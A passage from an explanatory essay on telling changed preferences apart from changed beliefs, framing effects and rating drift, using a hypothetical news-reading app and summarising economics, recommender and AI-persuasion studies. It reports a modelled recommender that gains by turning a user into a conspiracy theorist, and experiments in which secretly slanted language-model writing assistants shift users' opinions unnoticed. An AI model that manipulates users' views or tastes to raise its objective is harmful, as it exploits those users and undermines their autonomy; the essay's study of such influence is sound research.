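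The data include only searches with at least one click, and they over-represent searches that ended in a booking, so 6.7% is not Expedia's true booking rate. Comparing people after they click can also mislead, because someone who scrolls down to the twentieth hotel and clicks on it may be keener on it than someone who clicks on the first. A high position could therefore make people like a hotel slightly more even if booking rates after a click are equal.

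Opening a story in the reading app corresponds to clicking on a hotel, so position affects figures like the 30% and 60%. The app should also record what users do next, such as whether they finish the story. Moving politics to the top could double how often readers open political stories without making them more likely to finish.

### Choices that conflict

Randomising the label shows how much it changes behaviour, but some users open politics when politics has the label and football when politics doesn't. These users choose differently from the same options, and it isn't obvious which choice reflects their preference.

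Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose leaving such conflicts unresolved. They call a feature like the label an "ancillary condition", which may affect a choice but is irrelevant to how good the outcome is. To decide which features qualify, they suggest imagining someone else choosing on the person's behalf. A car's colour means the same whoever chooses it, so it is a feature of the car and not ancillary. When a person chooses is a condition of choosing, so it is ancillary.

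Under Bernheim and Rangel's rule, one option ranks strictly above another, roughly, if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. So if the label sways a user's choice between politics and football, the rule ranks neither above the other. It never overrides a choice, but it ranks very few options if presentation often affects what people choose. Bernheim and Rangel therefore let analysts exclude some choices, such as those made in situations that confuse or manipulate people, if the analysts can justify it.

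The rule suggests a demanding test for a changed preference. A user passes if she opens football both with and without the label in January, and politics both with and without it in June. But the app would have to show her both versions each time, and seeing one may affect how she responds to the other.

### Consistent and swayed choosers

In most data, each person sees only one version. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, work out what an analyst can still learn about a choice between two options. For the reading app, their assumptions are:

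- The label doesn't change which story a user prefers.
- Who sees the label is unrelated to how they would choose. Random assignment guarantees this.
- Anyone who would open the same story with or without the label prefers that story.
- The label never puts anyone off the story that carries it.

Suppose the app randomises the label and finds that 30% open politics when it is plain and 60% when it has the label. By the last assumption, the 30% who open the plain story would also open it with the label. The 40% who choose football despite the label would also choose it without. The label sways the remaining 30%. Among the consistent choosers, the share who prefer politics is

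0.30 / (0.30 + 0.40) ≈ 43%

The swayed users could all prefer football or all prefer politics, so the share in the whole population is between 30% and 60%.

The last assumption may be wrong, since some readers avoid a story because the app is pushing it. In the extreme case, 30% of readers open the politics story only without the label, another 60% open it only with the label, and 10% never open it. No reader can then be counted as certainly preferring politics, and the range widens to between 0% and 90%. An analyst can disprove the assumption by finding a group of users who open the story less often when it has the label, but the assumption could still be wrong if no such group is found.

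The 43% may not apply to everyone, because swayed users may have different preferences from consistent choosers. Goldin and Reck point out that people with more at stake have more reason to resist the presentation. If politics fans care more about their choice than football fans do, they will be over-represented among the consistent choosers.

The method has been applied to a US company's pension plan. When new employees had to sign up, 49% joined, and when the company enrolled them automatically, 86% stayed in. About 63% of employees were therefore consistent, meaning they would make the same choice under either system, and 78% of these preferred to be in the plan. In groups with more consistent employees, a larger share of those employees preferred to join, which suggests that employees swayed by the default were less likely to prefer the plan. Adjusting for pay, age, sex and race gives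 an estimate of 75% for all employees. A model in which the stakes determine who is consistent gives 69%. Without such assumptions, the share could be anywhere from 49% to 86%.

An experiment can narrow the range by making people harder to sway. Suppose the app asks a random group to read both headlines before choosing. In that group, 36% open politics without the label and 46% with it, so the label now sways only 10%. Of every 100 users, another 20 have become consistent, 6 choosing politics and 14 choosing football, so 30% of the newly consistent users prefer politics. The range for the population shrinks to between 36% and 46%. This assumes that the request makes nobody easier to sway and doesn't change anyone's preference.

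### When no presentation reveals the preference

Benkert and Netzer (2015), in *Informational Requirements of Nudging*, ask whether an analyst could recover a person's true preference after seeing her choice under every possible presentation. They show that the answer depends on how the person makes decisions.

In one model, a shopper picks her favourite available product from the first page of search results and turns to the second page only if nothing on the first is available. Her choices reveal how she ranks products on the same page, so an analyst who varies which products appear together can eventually work out her whole ranking, as long as there are at least three products.

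In another model, a reader takes the first option that is good enough. If she finds both politics and football good enough, she opens whichever comes first, and no reordering will show which she prefers. If she came to prefer politics to football during the spring, her choices would not show that either. The same is true of someone who always takes the default.

Benkert and Netzer assume that the analyst already knows which model applies. They suggest that eye-tracking or browsing records could help identify it, since choices alone may not be enough. For the reading app, the analyst could start with the log of which stories appeared on the screen.

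### Several labels, and the time people take

Real pages have many stories and often several labels. *Frame-Dependent Random Utility* (Cheung and Masatlioglu, 2025) assumes that a label can raise the value of the option that carries it but never lower it, and that it doesn't affect other options. People may differ in their tastes and in how much each label affects them.

This assumption has testable consequences. In an example from the paper, 70% of people choose product *a* when nothing has a label, 45% when only *b* or only *c* has one, and 10% when both do. These figures contradict the model. Under the model, anyone who switches from *a* to a rival when both rivals have labels would also switch to that rival if it alone had a label. Labelling either rival alone lowers *a*'s share by 25 points, so labelling both should lower it by at most 50. It falls by 60, which means that the labels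 also have some other effect, or that people's tastes changed between the observations.

The same assumption can help detect a change of preference. Suppose neither story has a label in January, and 30% of users open politics. In June football has the label, and 40% open politics. If a label can only help the story that carries it, fixed preferences would have produced at most 30% in June, so something about the users has changed. We can't infer this from the original example because the label there favours politics.

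Response times offer another kind of evidence. Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024), in *Time is Knowledge*, start from the common finding that people decide faster when their preference is stronger. Their method needs two presentations that push choices in opposite directions, such as a label on football for half of users and on politics for the other half.

Someone who has no preference between a football story and a politics story opens whichever has the label. Suppose she takes four seconds, whichever story that is. Users who open the labelled story faster than that would prefer it even without the label. An analyst doesn't know the four seconds in advance, but can find the time by which the share who open football when it has the label and the share who open politics when it has the label add up to 100%. If those shares are 58% for football and 42% for politics, an estimated 42% of users prefer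 politics.

This works only if both labels shift an indifferent person's view by the same amount, and if strength of preference relates to response speed in the same way in both versions when people choose the labelled story. Benkert and colleagues tested the method on an experiment in which about 600 people said whether they would get a COVID-19 vaccine. The share who declined was 34.2% when the default was no appointment, 30.3% when the default was an appointment, and 33.5% when there was no default. Using data from the two groups with defaults, the response-time method predicted that 33.8% would decline without one, while Goldin and Reck's formula for consistent choosers gave 31.5% and a simple average gave 32.3%.

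The prediction is very close, but the test is weak. The defaults changed the result by only 4 points, which is within the margin of error for groups of about 200. Any method that stayed between the two figures would have done well. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the data, the response-time method was the most accurate of the three in 57% of samples. In a reading app, response time also depends on scrolling, loading and practice. Dividing by each user's time on a simple baseline task helps, unless six months of use has made people faster at only one of the two tasks.

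### Retesting under a common presentation

The most practical remedy is to give everyone the unlabelled test page in both January and June. The app should also remove predicted ratings, which can shift people's own ratings, and keep the typeface, image sizes and rule for ordering stories the same. Then a change in the results can't come from a change in what the test page displays.

However, a presentation shared by all users can still favour one option. Benkert and Netzer note that a designer can sometimes remove a default, but options must always appear in some order or arrangement. A plain page may favour football if football headlines are easier to understand at a glance. Randomising the order stops either story from always having the better position, but the result still includes swayed users, whose choices depend on the order they see.

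A constant bias would matter less, because it would affect both months. The more serious problem is that long use of the app may change how people respond to the presentation. To check for this, the app can randomise the label on the test page in both months. Suppose that in January 30% open politics without the label and 60% with it, so 43% of consistent choosers prefer politics. The table shows four possible results for June, using Goldin and Reck's assumptions:

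| Open politics in June, plain / with label | Share of consistent choosers who prefer politics | Possible change in the whole population's share | Possible explanation without a changed preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% / 60% | 43% | −30 to +30 points | Users respond as before |
| 30% / 40% | 33% | −30 to +10 points | Users have learned to ignore the label |
| 15% / 60% | 27% | −45 to +30 points | Users now take a missing label to mean that a politics story is unimportant |
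| 65% / 80% | 76% | +5 to +50 points | None, unless beliefs have changed |

In the second row, a retest using only the plain page would show no change, while one using only the labelled page would show a fall of 20 points. The share among consistent choosers also falls, because 20% of users have stopped following the label and now count as consistent football readers. Only the last row establishes a rise, since at least 65% prefer politics in June and at most 60% did in January.

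The range in the first row is wide because the swayed users could have changed their minds without changing what they open on either page. For an auditor who wants to know what people are inclined to choose, identical results under both presentations are still good evidence that little has changed on average.

The third row is the most misleading for an auditor who uses only a plain page. The share of users who open politics halves, which the auditor could mistake for a loss of interest. If the app labelled every important politics story throughout the spring, its users have good reason to skip one without a label, and they may be as interested in important political news as they were in January.

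## Separating changed preferences from changed beliefs

Readers who learn to skip unlabelled stories have changed their beliefs, and perhaps nothing else. Beliefs can change for other reasons too. Suppose the reading app's city will soon vote on rent controls, and users open a politics story partly in the hope of learning something useful about the vote. Let p be the chance they give the story of being useful, and v the value to them of a useful story. Suppose also that the log-odds of opening it (the logarithm of the chance that they open it divided by the chance that they don't) follow a simple formula:

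log-odds = −2.1 + p × v

In January, users think a story has a 50% chance of being useful (p = 0.5) and value a useful story at v = 2.5. The log-odds of opening it are −0.85, so 30% of users do. If users become certain by June that the story will be useful, p rises to 1, the log-odds rise to 0.4, and 60% open it. If their beliefs instead stay the same but they come to care twice as much about a useful story, v rises to 5 and 60% again open it. Choices depend only on the product p × v, which doubles from 1.25 to 2.5 in both cases.

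The two percentages alone can't even tell us whether the value rose or fell. If p was 0.25 and v was 5 in January, and p was 1 and v was 2.5 in June, the shares are still 30% in January and 60% in June. In this case, users open twice as many politics stories in June, although they care half as much about a useful one.

### Why more data on behaviour doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general result. They explain a person's behaviour with a *reward function*, which gives the value to her of each action in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner includes her biases, false beliefs and limited foresight. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. This is almost trivial to prove,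 because a planner can produce the observed behaviour regardless of the rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so a longer record of her choices would not help identify her reward function.

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest, which here means the one that the shortest computer program can describe. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of the behaviour itself, and some absurd explanations are barely longer than that. One is that the person values nothing and just acts as she does. Another is that, at every moment, she values doing exactly what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic explanation is longer, because it has to specify when people make mistakes and how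 large the mistakes are. We can't even use simplicity to tell whether someone likes a thing or hates it. If we reverse all her values and assume that she pursues whatever she values least, the predicted behaviour is the same and the explanation is about as short.

They give the example of a poker game between Alice and Bob. Alice has a very strong hand, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. Her goals are opposite in these two accounts, but she calls in both because her beliefs about Bob's hand also differ.

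If Alice knew Bob's hand, we could tell from her play which goal she has, but only by assuming that she acts sensibly on what she knows. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative" because they concern what counts as a reasonable way to pursue a goal and can't come from observation alone. People agree fairly often about what others want, which suggests that they share many of these assumptions.

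For the reading app, the log-odds formula is one such assumption. It rules out readers who seek out stories they expect to be useless, and it turns the two percentages into the products 1.25 and 2.5. An analyst who assumes that beliefs stayed the same will conclude that the value of a useful story doubled, while one who assumes that values stayed the same will conclude that users now think the story twice as likely to be useful. An analyst unwilling to assume either has to find out what users believe.

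The same ambiguity arises when a system may have manipulated someone. Suppose a person buys a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement. The advertisement may have changed her preferences, so that buying the product was rational, or it may have overridden her judgement while her preferences stayed the same. Armstrong and Mindermann show that their framework can express both descriptions and that both fit her behaviour. They consider the first unlikely because of prior beliefs about human values, and her purchases can't confirm that judgement.

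### Changed tastes and discovered tastes

People can also have false beliefs about their own tastes. A reader who tries politics stories for the first time and likes them will open more of them afterwards, even on a neutral test page, although she might have enjoyed them just as much had she tried them earlier.

Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, model this process. Their consumer has fixed tastes that she doesn't know. Whenever she consumes something, she compares her enjoyment with what she expected and revises her estimates by least squares, the usual statistical method for fitting a line to data:

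new estimate = old estimate + weight × (enjoyment − expected enjoyment)

Each good has a different weight, which depends on what she has just consumed and on which goods she has had together in the past. If she has always had two goods together, she can't tell which of them she enjoyed.

One of their simulations has two goods that are each worth 1 to the consumer, who starts out thinking that they are worth 0.9 and 1.2. Suppose these are politics and football stories, and that a reader based her estimates on one earlier story of each kind. Suppose also that her enjoyment no longer varies by chance, and that she judges a digest of several stories only as a whole. Her estimates after her next visit depend on what the app shows her:

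| The app shows | Expected enjoyment | Actual enjoyment | New estimate for politics | New estimate for football |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One politics story | 0.9 | 1 | 0.95 | 1.20 |
| One football story | 1.2 | 1 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| A digest with one of each | 2.1 | 2 | 0.87 | 1.17 |
| A digest with two politics stories and one football story | 3.0 | 3 | 0.90 | 1.20 |
| A digest with three politics stories and one football story | 3.9 | 4 | 0.93 | 1.21 |

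Reading stories separately corrects both of the reader's estimates, which reach 0.99 and 1.02 after nine more stories of each kind. A digest with one of each is slightly worse than she expected, and because she can't tell which story was responsible, she lowers both estimates, including the one for politics that was already too low. However many of these digests she reads, she still thinks football is worth 0.3 more than politics. If the digest has two politics stories and one football story, her errors cancel out exactly and she learns nothing. If it has three politics stories and one football story, it is better than she expected, so she raises her estimate for football even though it was already too high.

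Della Lena and colleagues show that a platform can slow a user's learning about her own tastes by repeating the combinations she has already seen most often. It can do this without knowing her true tastes or her current estimates of them, though it would need to know both to design digests that mislead her in a particular way. Recommenders that favour popular items do something similar. Breaking up the usual combinations speeds up learning, and in the long run the best approach is to show each kind of item alone and equally often. The expected total squared error in her estimates is then σ²n²/t, where n is the number of kinds of item, t is the number of experiences of a standard size, and σ² is the variance of the random variation in her enjoyment. No other sequence gives a lower expected error. With twice as many kinds of item, she needs four times as many experiences to reach the same total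 error.

The paper is theoretical, and real readers don't run regressions on their past enjoyment as its model assumes. But it describes how the app could produce the rise from 30% to 60% without changing users' tastes. In spring, the app stops putting politics into mixed digests and starts showing it separately, and users find out that they like it. An app could also leave politics in the digests, so that users never find out and their choices don't change.

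To distinguish a discovered taste from a changed one, the app can ask users how much they expect to enjoy a story and then how much they did enjoy it. If users expect to rate politics stories 2 out of 5 in January but rate them 4 after reading, and in June both expect and give a 4, they have discovered a taste. If they both expect and give a 2 in January but a 4 in June, their taste has changed, provided that the stories are of similar quality. The app would have to ask a random sample of users to read the stories, because people who choose to open politics stories in January probably already like them.

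Even this comparison can't show what would have happened if users had read as much politics in January as they had by June. Someone who follows a political story for months may enjoy the next instalment more because she knows the people in it. Whether her taste has changed, or she has discovered that she likes politics once she understands it, depends on how we define what she has a taste for. Della Lena and colleagues assume fixed tastes, so we can't use their model to decide. Their model also reproduces some of the shifting and inconsistent evaluations that psychologists usually treat as evidence that people construct preferences on the spot, so we can't use those patterns to decide either.

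### One hidden state or two

Researchers who model how AI systems influence people have to decide whether to represent beliefs and preferences separately. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) combines them in a person's "cognitive state", which includes anything that affects how she evaluates what the system does, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change this state.

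In one example, a recommender can turn a user called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob hates conspiracy content at first, so he scores the first exposure −100. Once he is a conspiracy theorist, he scores each further exposure +100. A system that maximises the sum of Bob's evaluations at the time will always convert him if it plans over more than two steps.

A state that combines preferences and beliefs is enough to demonstrate this incentive, and the modeller doesn't have to separate the two when the data may not support it. But Bob may have acquired a taste for conspiracy stories, or he may have come to believe them. Accurate information might reverse the change if he believes them, but would probably do much less if he just enjoys them. The model allows a researcher to split the state into these parts but doesn't require it. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story about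 the same mathematics can make the influence seem desirable, so the formal structure alone may not settle which kinds of influence are acceptable.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, use separate variables for a person's preferences and her beliefs. They also separate the AI system's action from the way it presents information. The belief variable lets them state a rule against misleading people: on average, the system must not increase the factual errors in beliefs that shape a person's preferences. The system can still change someone's choices without breaking this rule, for example by correctly telling her that a vote will affect her rent.

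However, the system can't observe either variable directly and has to infer both from the same clicks, answers and conversations. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this problem has no solution without further assumptions. Kanwal and Tran leave several of the necessary choices open, including how to estimate factual error, and they acknowledge that beliefs and preferences may affect each other. Their belief variable also covers only beliefs about the world and the person's circumstances, so it has no obvious place for a reader's mistaken estimate of how much she would enjoy politics.

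An analyst can predict clicks on the ordinary page from the product p × v alone, but needs to know p and v separately to predict how users would respond to a fact-check. Separating them requires data on beliefs.

### Asking people what they believe

Platforms rarely have data on what people expect from things they haven't tried. As *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) explains, using a platform produces ratings and viewing records but doesn't record these expectations. Researchers have to ask people about them, both before and after a recommendation, to learn how it changed them.

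Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, did this in an experiment on MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films but doesn't stream them. For each user, they took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and grouped films of similar rank into threes. They randomly assigned the films in each group to three conditions:

- The site could recommend the film on the home page, and could ask the user about it in a survey.
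- The site could ask about the film but not recommend it.
- The site did neither.

The survey appeared when users returned to the site, at most once a day. It showed the titles and posters of ten films, without the site's predicted ratings. For each film they hadn't seen, users predicted the rating they would give it and said how certain they were. Some films appeared again in the next visit's survey, so the researchers could compare users' beliefs before and after a recommendation.

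The main analysis covers 1,006 users over about six months in 2021. In the researchers' preferred comparison, users watched 1.2% of the films in the control condition, 1.4% of those in the survey-only condition and 3.2% of those in the recommendation condition. In other versions of the analysis, recommending a film increased viewing by 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points more than the survey alone did. The difference between 1.2% and 1.4% shows that asking about a film made people slightly more likely to watch it. An auditor who asks about beliefs should therefore leave some users or stories out of the survey.

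Users' answers seem to be informative. On average, their expected ratings matched the ratings they gave after watching, and individual ratings differed more from expectations when users had said they were less certain. The answers also predicted viewing. An expected rating one point higher, on a scale up to 5, was associated with an increase of about 1 percentage point in the chance of watching, and moving from complete certainty to complete uncertainty was associated with a fall of about 3 percentage points.

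Recommendations had no detectable effect on beliefs on average, but they did have one when users were very uncertain about a film beforehand. For users at the top of the uncertainty scale, which runs from 0 to 1, a recommendation reduced uncertainty by about 0.017 and brought the expected rating about 0.055 points closer to the site's prediction. Aridor and colleagues conclude that recommendations work partly by informing people.

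However, these changes are too small to explain much of the extra viewing. Given how strongly beliefs predicted viewing, they would raise the chance of watching a film by about 0.1 percentage points, compared with the 1.8 points that recommendation added. Part of the gap may come from missing data. If a recommendation convinced someone to watch a film straight away, the film dropped out of the later survey, so the survey may have missed the largest changes in belief. Attention may also explain part of the gap. A recommended film could appear on the home page repeatedly, with a predicted rating and a link to more details, while a survey question showed the poster only briefly. Users were 4.5 percentage points more likely to visit a film's details page if it was recommended, from a base of 1.2%.

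An AI assistant can change a belief in a single reply, so researchers can measure the belief immediately before and after. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) had 304 people use a slider from 0% to 100% to rate how likely a factual claim was to be true, or how much they agreed with an opinion, then read an AI response and move the slider again. Beliefs changed most after detailed responses in a moderately confident tone. Some participants seemed to move away from the AI's position. The researchers had also asked participants what they thought that position was, and the answers showed that those who moved away had often misunderstood which side the AI was on.

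Their factual questions suit this purpose better than their opinion questions. If someone agrees more strongly that a rent policy is fair after talking to an assistant, she may have learned something about its effects or come to care more about tenants. Her answer about fairness depends on both p and v, as her choices do. An auditor should ask about checkable facts, such as whether the vote will affect rents in her street.

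### When reported beliefs lag behind

People's reports of their beliefs also contain errors. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which 240 people worked with an AI system on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. In each of the 7,200 trials, a participant saw the AI's answer, decided whether to use it and learned whether it was correct. Participants then reported, from 0 to 100, how likely they thought the AI was to be correct in future.

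In 67.3% of trials the report didn't change at all, and in 76.4% it changed by less than five points. Overall, reports moved about half as far as they should have under a standard formula for learning from evidence (a slope of 0.494). Among reports that changed, the slope was 0.949, so the average combines many reports that stayed the same with fewer that moved almost as far as they should have. Biswas and colleagues warn against concluding that the people whose reports moved were nearly ideal learners, because those reports were selected for having moved. A report may have stayed the same because the person learned nothing, because her belief changed too little for her to bother moving the slider, or because she rounded her answer or was tired.

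Errors like these can turn a changed belief into an apparent change of preference. Suppose every user of the reading app actually went from p = 0.5 in January to p = 1 in June, while v stayed at 2.5. If two-thirds of them still report 0.5 in June and the rest report 1, the average report is 0.67. The analyst knows from the 60% share that p × v is now 2.5, divides by that average, and gets v = 3.75, so the value of a useful story seems to have risen by half.

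This experiment is an extreme case because participants answered the same question every few minutes, which made it easy to repeat their last answer. Some of them also probably hadn't changed their minds. People who answer once in January and once in June are less likely to remember what they said. The app could also ask a new random sample of users in June, so that nobody has an earlier answer to repeat, but this wouldn't stop people from rounding.

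### Correcting a belief and measuring again

Instead of relying on reports, an auditor can try to give everyone the same belief and then observe what they choose. This is the equivalent of showing Alice Bob's cards. Suppose that in June the app tells one random group of users, truthfully, that about half of the stories on a test page contain something useful about the vote. It shows another random group stories that editors have checked, and tells them that every one is useful. If users accept what the app tells them, p is 0.5 in one group and 1 in the other:

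| What changed since January | p and v in June | Ordinary page | Told that half are useful | Told that all are useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only beliefs | 1 and 2.5 | 60% | 30% | 60% |
| Both | 0.75 and 3.33 | 60% | 39% | 77% |
| Only the value of a useful story | 0.5 and 5 | 60% | 60% | 95% |

The ordinary page gives the same result in every row, but the test pages don't. The difference in log-odds between the two test groups is half of v, so the auditor can calculate v without knowing what users believed beforehand. Running the test in both months shows whether v has changed.

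Where people have a specific false belief, the auditor can correct it for a random half of them and compare the two halves' choices. Kanwal and Tran mention their earlier research, in which students' preferences about education rested partly on inaccurate folk theories, and correcting these theories changed the preferences. Someone who measured only the students' original preferences would have attributed them to the students' values, even though they depended partly on false beliefs.

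Corrections don't always work. If users distrust the app or skip the message, p stays the same and the auditor will mistake an uncorrected belief for a changed preference. Asking users afterwards what they now believe helps, although those answers have the errors described above. The message may also do more than correct a belief, because it reminds users of the vote, and a story that editors have checked for usefulness may also be better written. A control group should see a message of similar length on the same subject that leaves out the disputed fact.

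A belief can also create a taste that outlasts it. Suppose users started reading politics in March because the app had led them to think, wrongly, that the vote would double their rent. By June many of them enjoy following politics for its own sake. The app then corrects the error and p returns to 0.5, but 45% of users open the story, up from 30% in January. Under the formula, v has risen from 2.5 to 3.8. The interest that grew out of the false belief remains after the correction, and it counts as a changed preference if it lasts.

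## Asking people directly, and how their answers are shaped too

Asking users in January and again in June how much they like politics stories would be much simpler than using test pages and corrected beliefs. A question can cover stories the app never showed them, and it gives them time to think. Lerman recommends surveys inside platforms partly for this reason.

But Lerman also warns that exposure to an algorithm may reshape people's values and their sense of who they are. Someone who answers in June has spent months reading what the app chose for her, so the process the auditor wants to check has partly shaped her answer. Suppose the app asks users to rate politics stories out of 10, and the share who give at least 6 rises from 30% in January to 60% in June. The share may have risen because users like politics more. It may also have risen because the app displayed a predicted rating next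 to the question, users started to use the scale differently, or an AI assistant helped them answer.

### Ratings that follow a displayed prediction

In *Is seeing believing?* (2003), Cosley, Lam and colleagues asked people to re-rate films they had already rated. People mostly repeated their earlier ratings when the screen showed no prediction. When it showed a "predicted" rating one point above or below the earlier one, their new ratings tended to move toward it. Psychologists call this *anchoring*, in which people start from a number they have just seen and don't adjust far enough away from it.

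These people had watched the films before the study, so the prediction may only have affected how they remembered them. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2011), in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, therefore asked people to rate something they had just watched. In their first experiment, 206 people saw the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it from 1 to 5. The researchers told most of them that a recommender expected them to give it 1.5 or 4.5, although they had made up both numbers. People who saw no prediction gave the episode 3.22 on average. The others gave these average ratings:

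| When and how people saw the prediction | Prediction of 1.5 | Prediction of 4.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the episode | 2.78 | 3.48 | 0.70 |
| After the episode | 2.88 | 3.43 | 0.55 |
| Before the episode, from a system "in its early stages of development" | 2.83 | 3.08 | 0.25 |

The difference of 0.70 is about 0.71 standard deviations. If ratings in the reading app follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would raise the share of users above a fixed cut-off from 30% to about 57%. The app could therefore produce nearly all of the rise by showing low predictions for politics stories in January and high ones in June.

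Altering a real recommender's predictions has a similar effect. In a second experiment, 197 people watched shows that a working recommender had picked for them, and the researchers raised or lowered some of the displayed predictions by 1.5 points. On average, people who saw a raised prediction rated the show 0.40 points above the recommender's true prediction, and those who saw a lowered one rated it 0.12 points below. Showing an accurate prediction made no difference compared with showing none. In a third experiment, 61 people rated jokes, and their ratings moved by about 0.35 points for each one-point change to the prediction.

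It's less clear whether people's liking changed or only their ratings. A prediction shown after the episode can't change how much someone enjoyed watching it, yet it had about the same effect on ratings as one shown before. The researchers conclude that the prediction influences people as they work out their answer. But with only about 30 people in each group, the difference between 0.70 and 0.55 has a margin of error of roughly 0.65 points, so some of the effect could still have come from the viewing itself.

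The prediction also had little effect when it came from a system described as still in development, so people weren't just copying the last number they saw. *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013), the journal version of the study, makes the same point. People seem to treat a trusted prediction as evidence about the show or their own taste, and someone who accepts it may really come to think better of the show.

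Emory Business' *Online ratings systems shouldn't just be a numbers game* (2020) describes later experiments in which Bockstedt and his co-authors found considerably more bias when the prediction was shown as a precise number than when it was shown as stars or a thumbs-up. If the prediction worked only by persuading people that a show was good, stars should bias them almost as much as a number. Much of the effect is therefore probably on the number people report, although a precise prediction may also look more trustworthy.

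Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues note in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (2019) that recommendations influence people's economic behaviour as well as their ratings. If that behaviour is an offer to pay a certain price, it doesn't settle whether their preferences changed, since people can anchor on prices too, as the wine bids showed. A better test would be to let people choose weeks later, without seeing a prediction, whether to watch another episode.

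As with the "top story" label, the reading app can measure how predicted ratings affect its survey by hiding them from a random half of its users in June, as long as it asks about stories they haven't seen before. Recommenders also learn from ratings, so inflated ones could lead the app to put more politics on the page.

### When the scale moves

People's own recent ratings can also anchor their next one. Slee (2009), in *Netflix Prize*, discusses the work of Potter, a contestant in Netflix's public competition to predict users' ratings. Someone who has just watched three four-star films will probably give a slightly better film five stars, but after several one-star films she might give it only four or even three. Potter found this inertia in Netflix's data and corrected for it.

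Over several months, a person's standard for the numbers on a rating scale can change. A patient who has lived with severe pain for a year may rate as 4 a pain she would once have rated as 6. Health researchers call this *recalibration*, which is one kind of *response shift*, a change in the meaning of someone's answers.

Suppose a reader gives politics stories 5 out of 10 in January, when a 10 means the most gripping investigation she can remember. The app then shows her mostly thin, repetitive stories. By June she no longer expects anything gripping, so a solid article would get a 10, and she gives politics stories a 6 even though she likes them as much as before. If 30% of users gave at least 6 in January and another 30% gave exactly 5, and everyone's ratings rise by one point for the same reason, the share giving at least 6 reaches 60%.

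*Anchoring vignettes* can reveal this kind of drift. Despite the name, they have nothing to do with displayed predictions. They are short descriptions of fictional people, whom respondents rate on the same scale as themselves. For example, the survey could describe Ana, who opens a politics story about once a week and rarely finishes it, and Ben, who reads one most days and usually finishes. It would then ask how much Ana, Ben and the respondent each like politics stories:

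| Person rated | January | June, if only the scale has moved | June, if the reader likes politics more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| The reader herself | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Ben | 7 | 8 | 7 |

The reader's own rating rises from 5 to 6 in both cases. But if only the scale has moved, she still places herself halfway between Ana and Ben, whereas if she likes politics more, she places herself closer to Ben.

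This method assumes that people use the scale the same way for Ana and Ben as for themselves, and understand the descriptions the same way in both months. The app could undermine the second assumption. If most of its politics stories were about parliamentary debates in January and celebrity feuds in June, readers may imagine a different Ana in June. Vignettes also can't correct for anchoring on a displayed prediction. The prediction raises the reader's rating of her own stories but not her ratings of Ana and Ben, just as a real increase in liking would.

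Researchers can avoid numerical ratings by asking users whether they would rather read about politics or football. Drift that affects both topics equally then cancels out. Researchers can also ask people in June how much they liked politics in January, so that both ratings use June's scale. But this relies on people remembering their earlier opinions accurately, and an AI system can affect those memories too.

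### Answers that an AI system helps to write

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote without help. The others saw suggested text from the language model GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. Participants could accept the suggestions word by word or ignore them.

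People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue in a given sentence that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Convenience explains part of this. On a scale from −1 to 1, the assistant moved the average opinion in the posts by 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds, but still by 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes.

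Participants then answered a survey without the assistant. In the control group, 35% said that social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. The two assistants shifted opinions by 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations. Few people noticed any slant. Even when the assistant's suggestions contradicted their own views, more than half agreed that the suggestions were balanced and reasonable.

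The researchers didn't ask for participants' opinions beforehand, in case stating an opinion committed them to it. Instead, they asked participants at the end what they had thought before the task. Random assignment should have made the groups' earlier opinions similar, but the assistant shifted the recalled opinions by 14% of a standard deviation. Subtracting recalled opinions from current ones would therefore have underestimated the change.

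Later experiments by Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others avoided this problem. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that one of them recorded participants' opinions weeks before they wrote. The 1,097 participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those with a biased assistant moved from their earlier positions towards the assistant's, while the control group didn't move. Warning people about the bias beforehand or telling them about it afterwards didn't reduce the shift.

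In the other experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. The assistant moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Reading the same arguments as a fixed list had a smaller effect, so new information probably doesn't explain the whole shift. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of assistant users who accepted none of its words. These people weren't randomly assigned to that group, but this probably made the measured shift smaller, because Jakesch and colleagues found that people who disagreed with the model accepted fewer suggestions.

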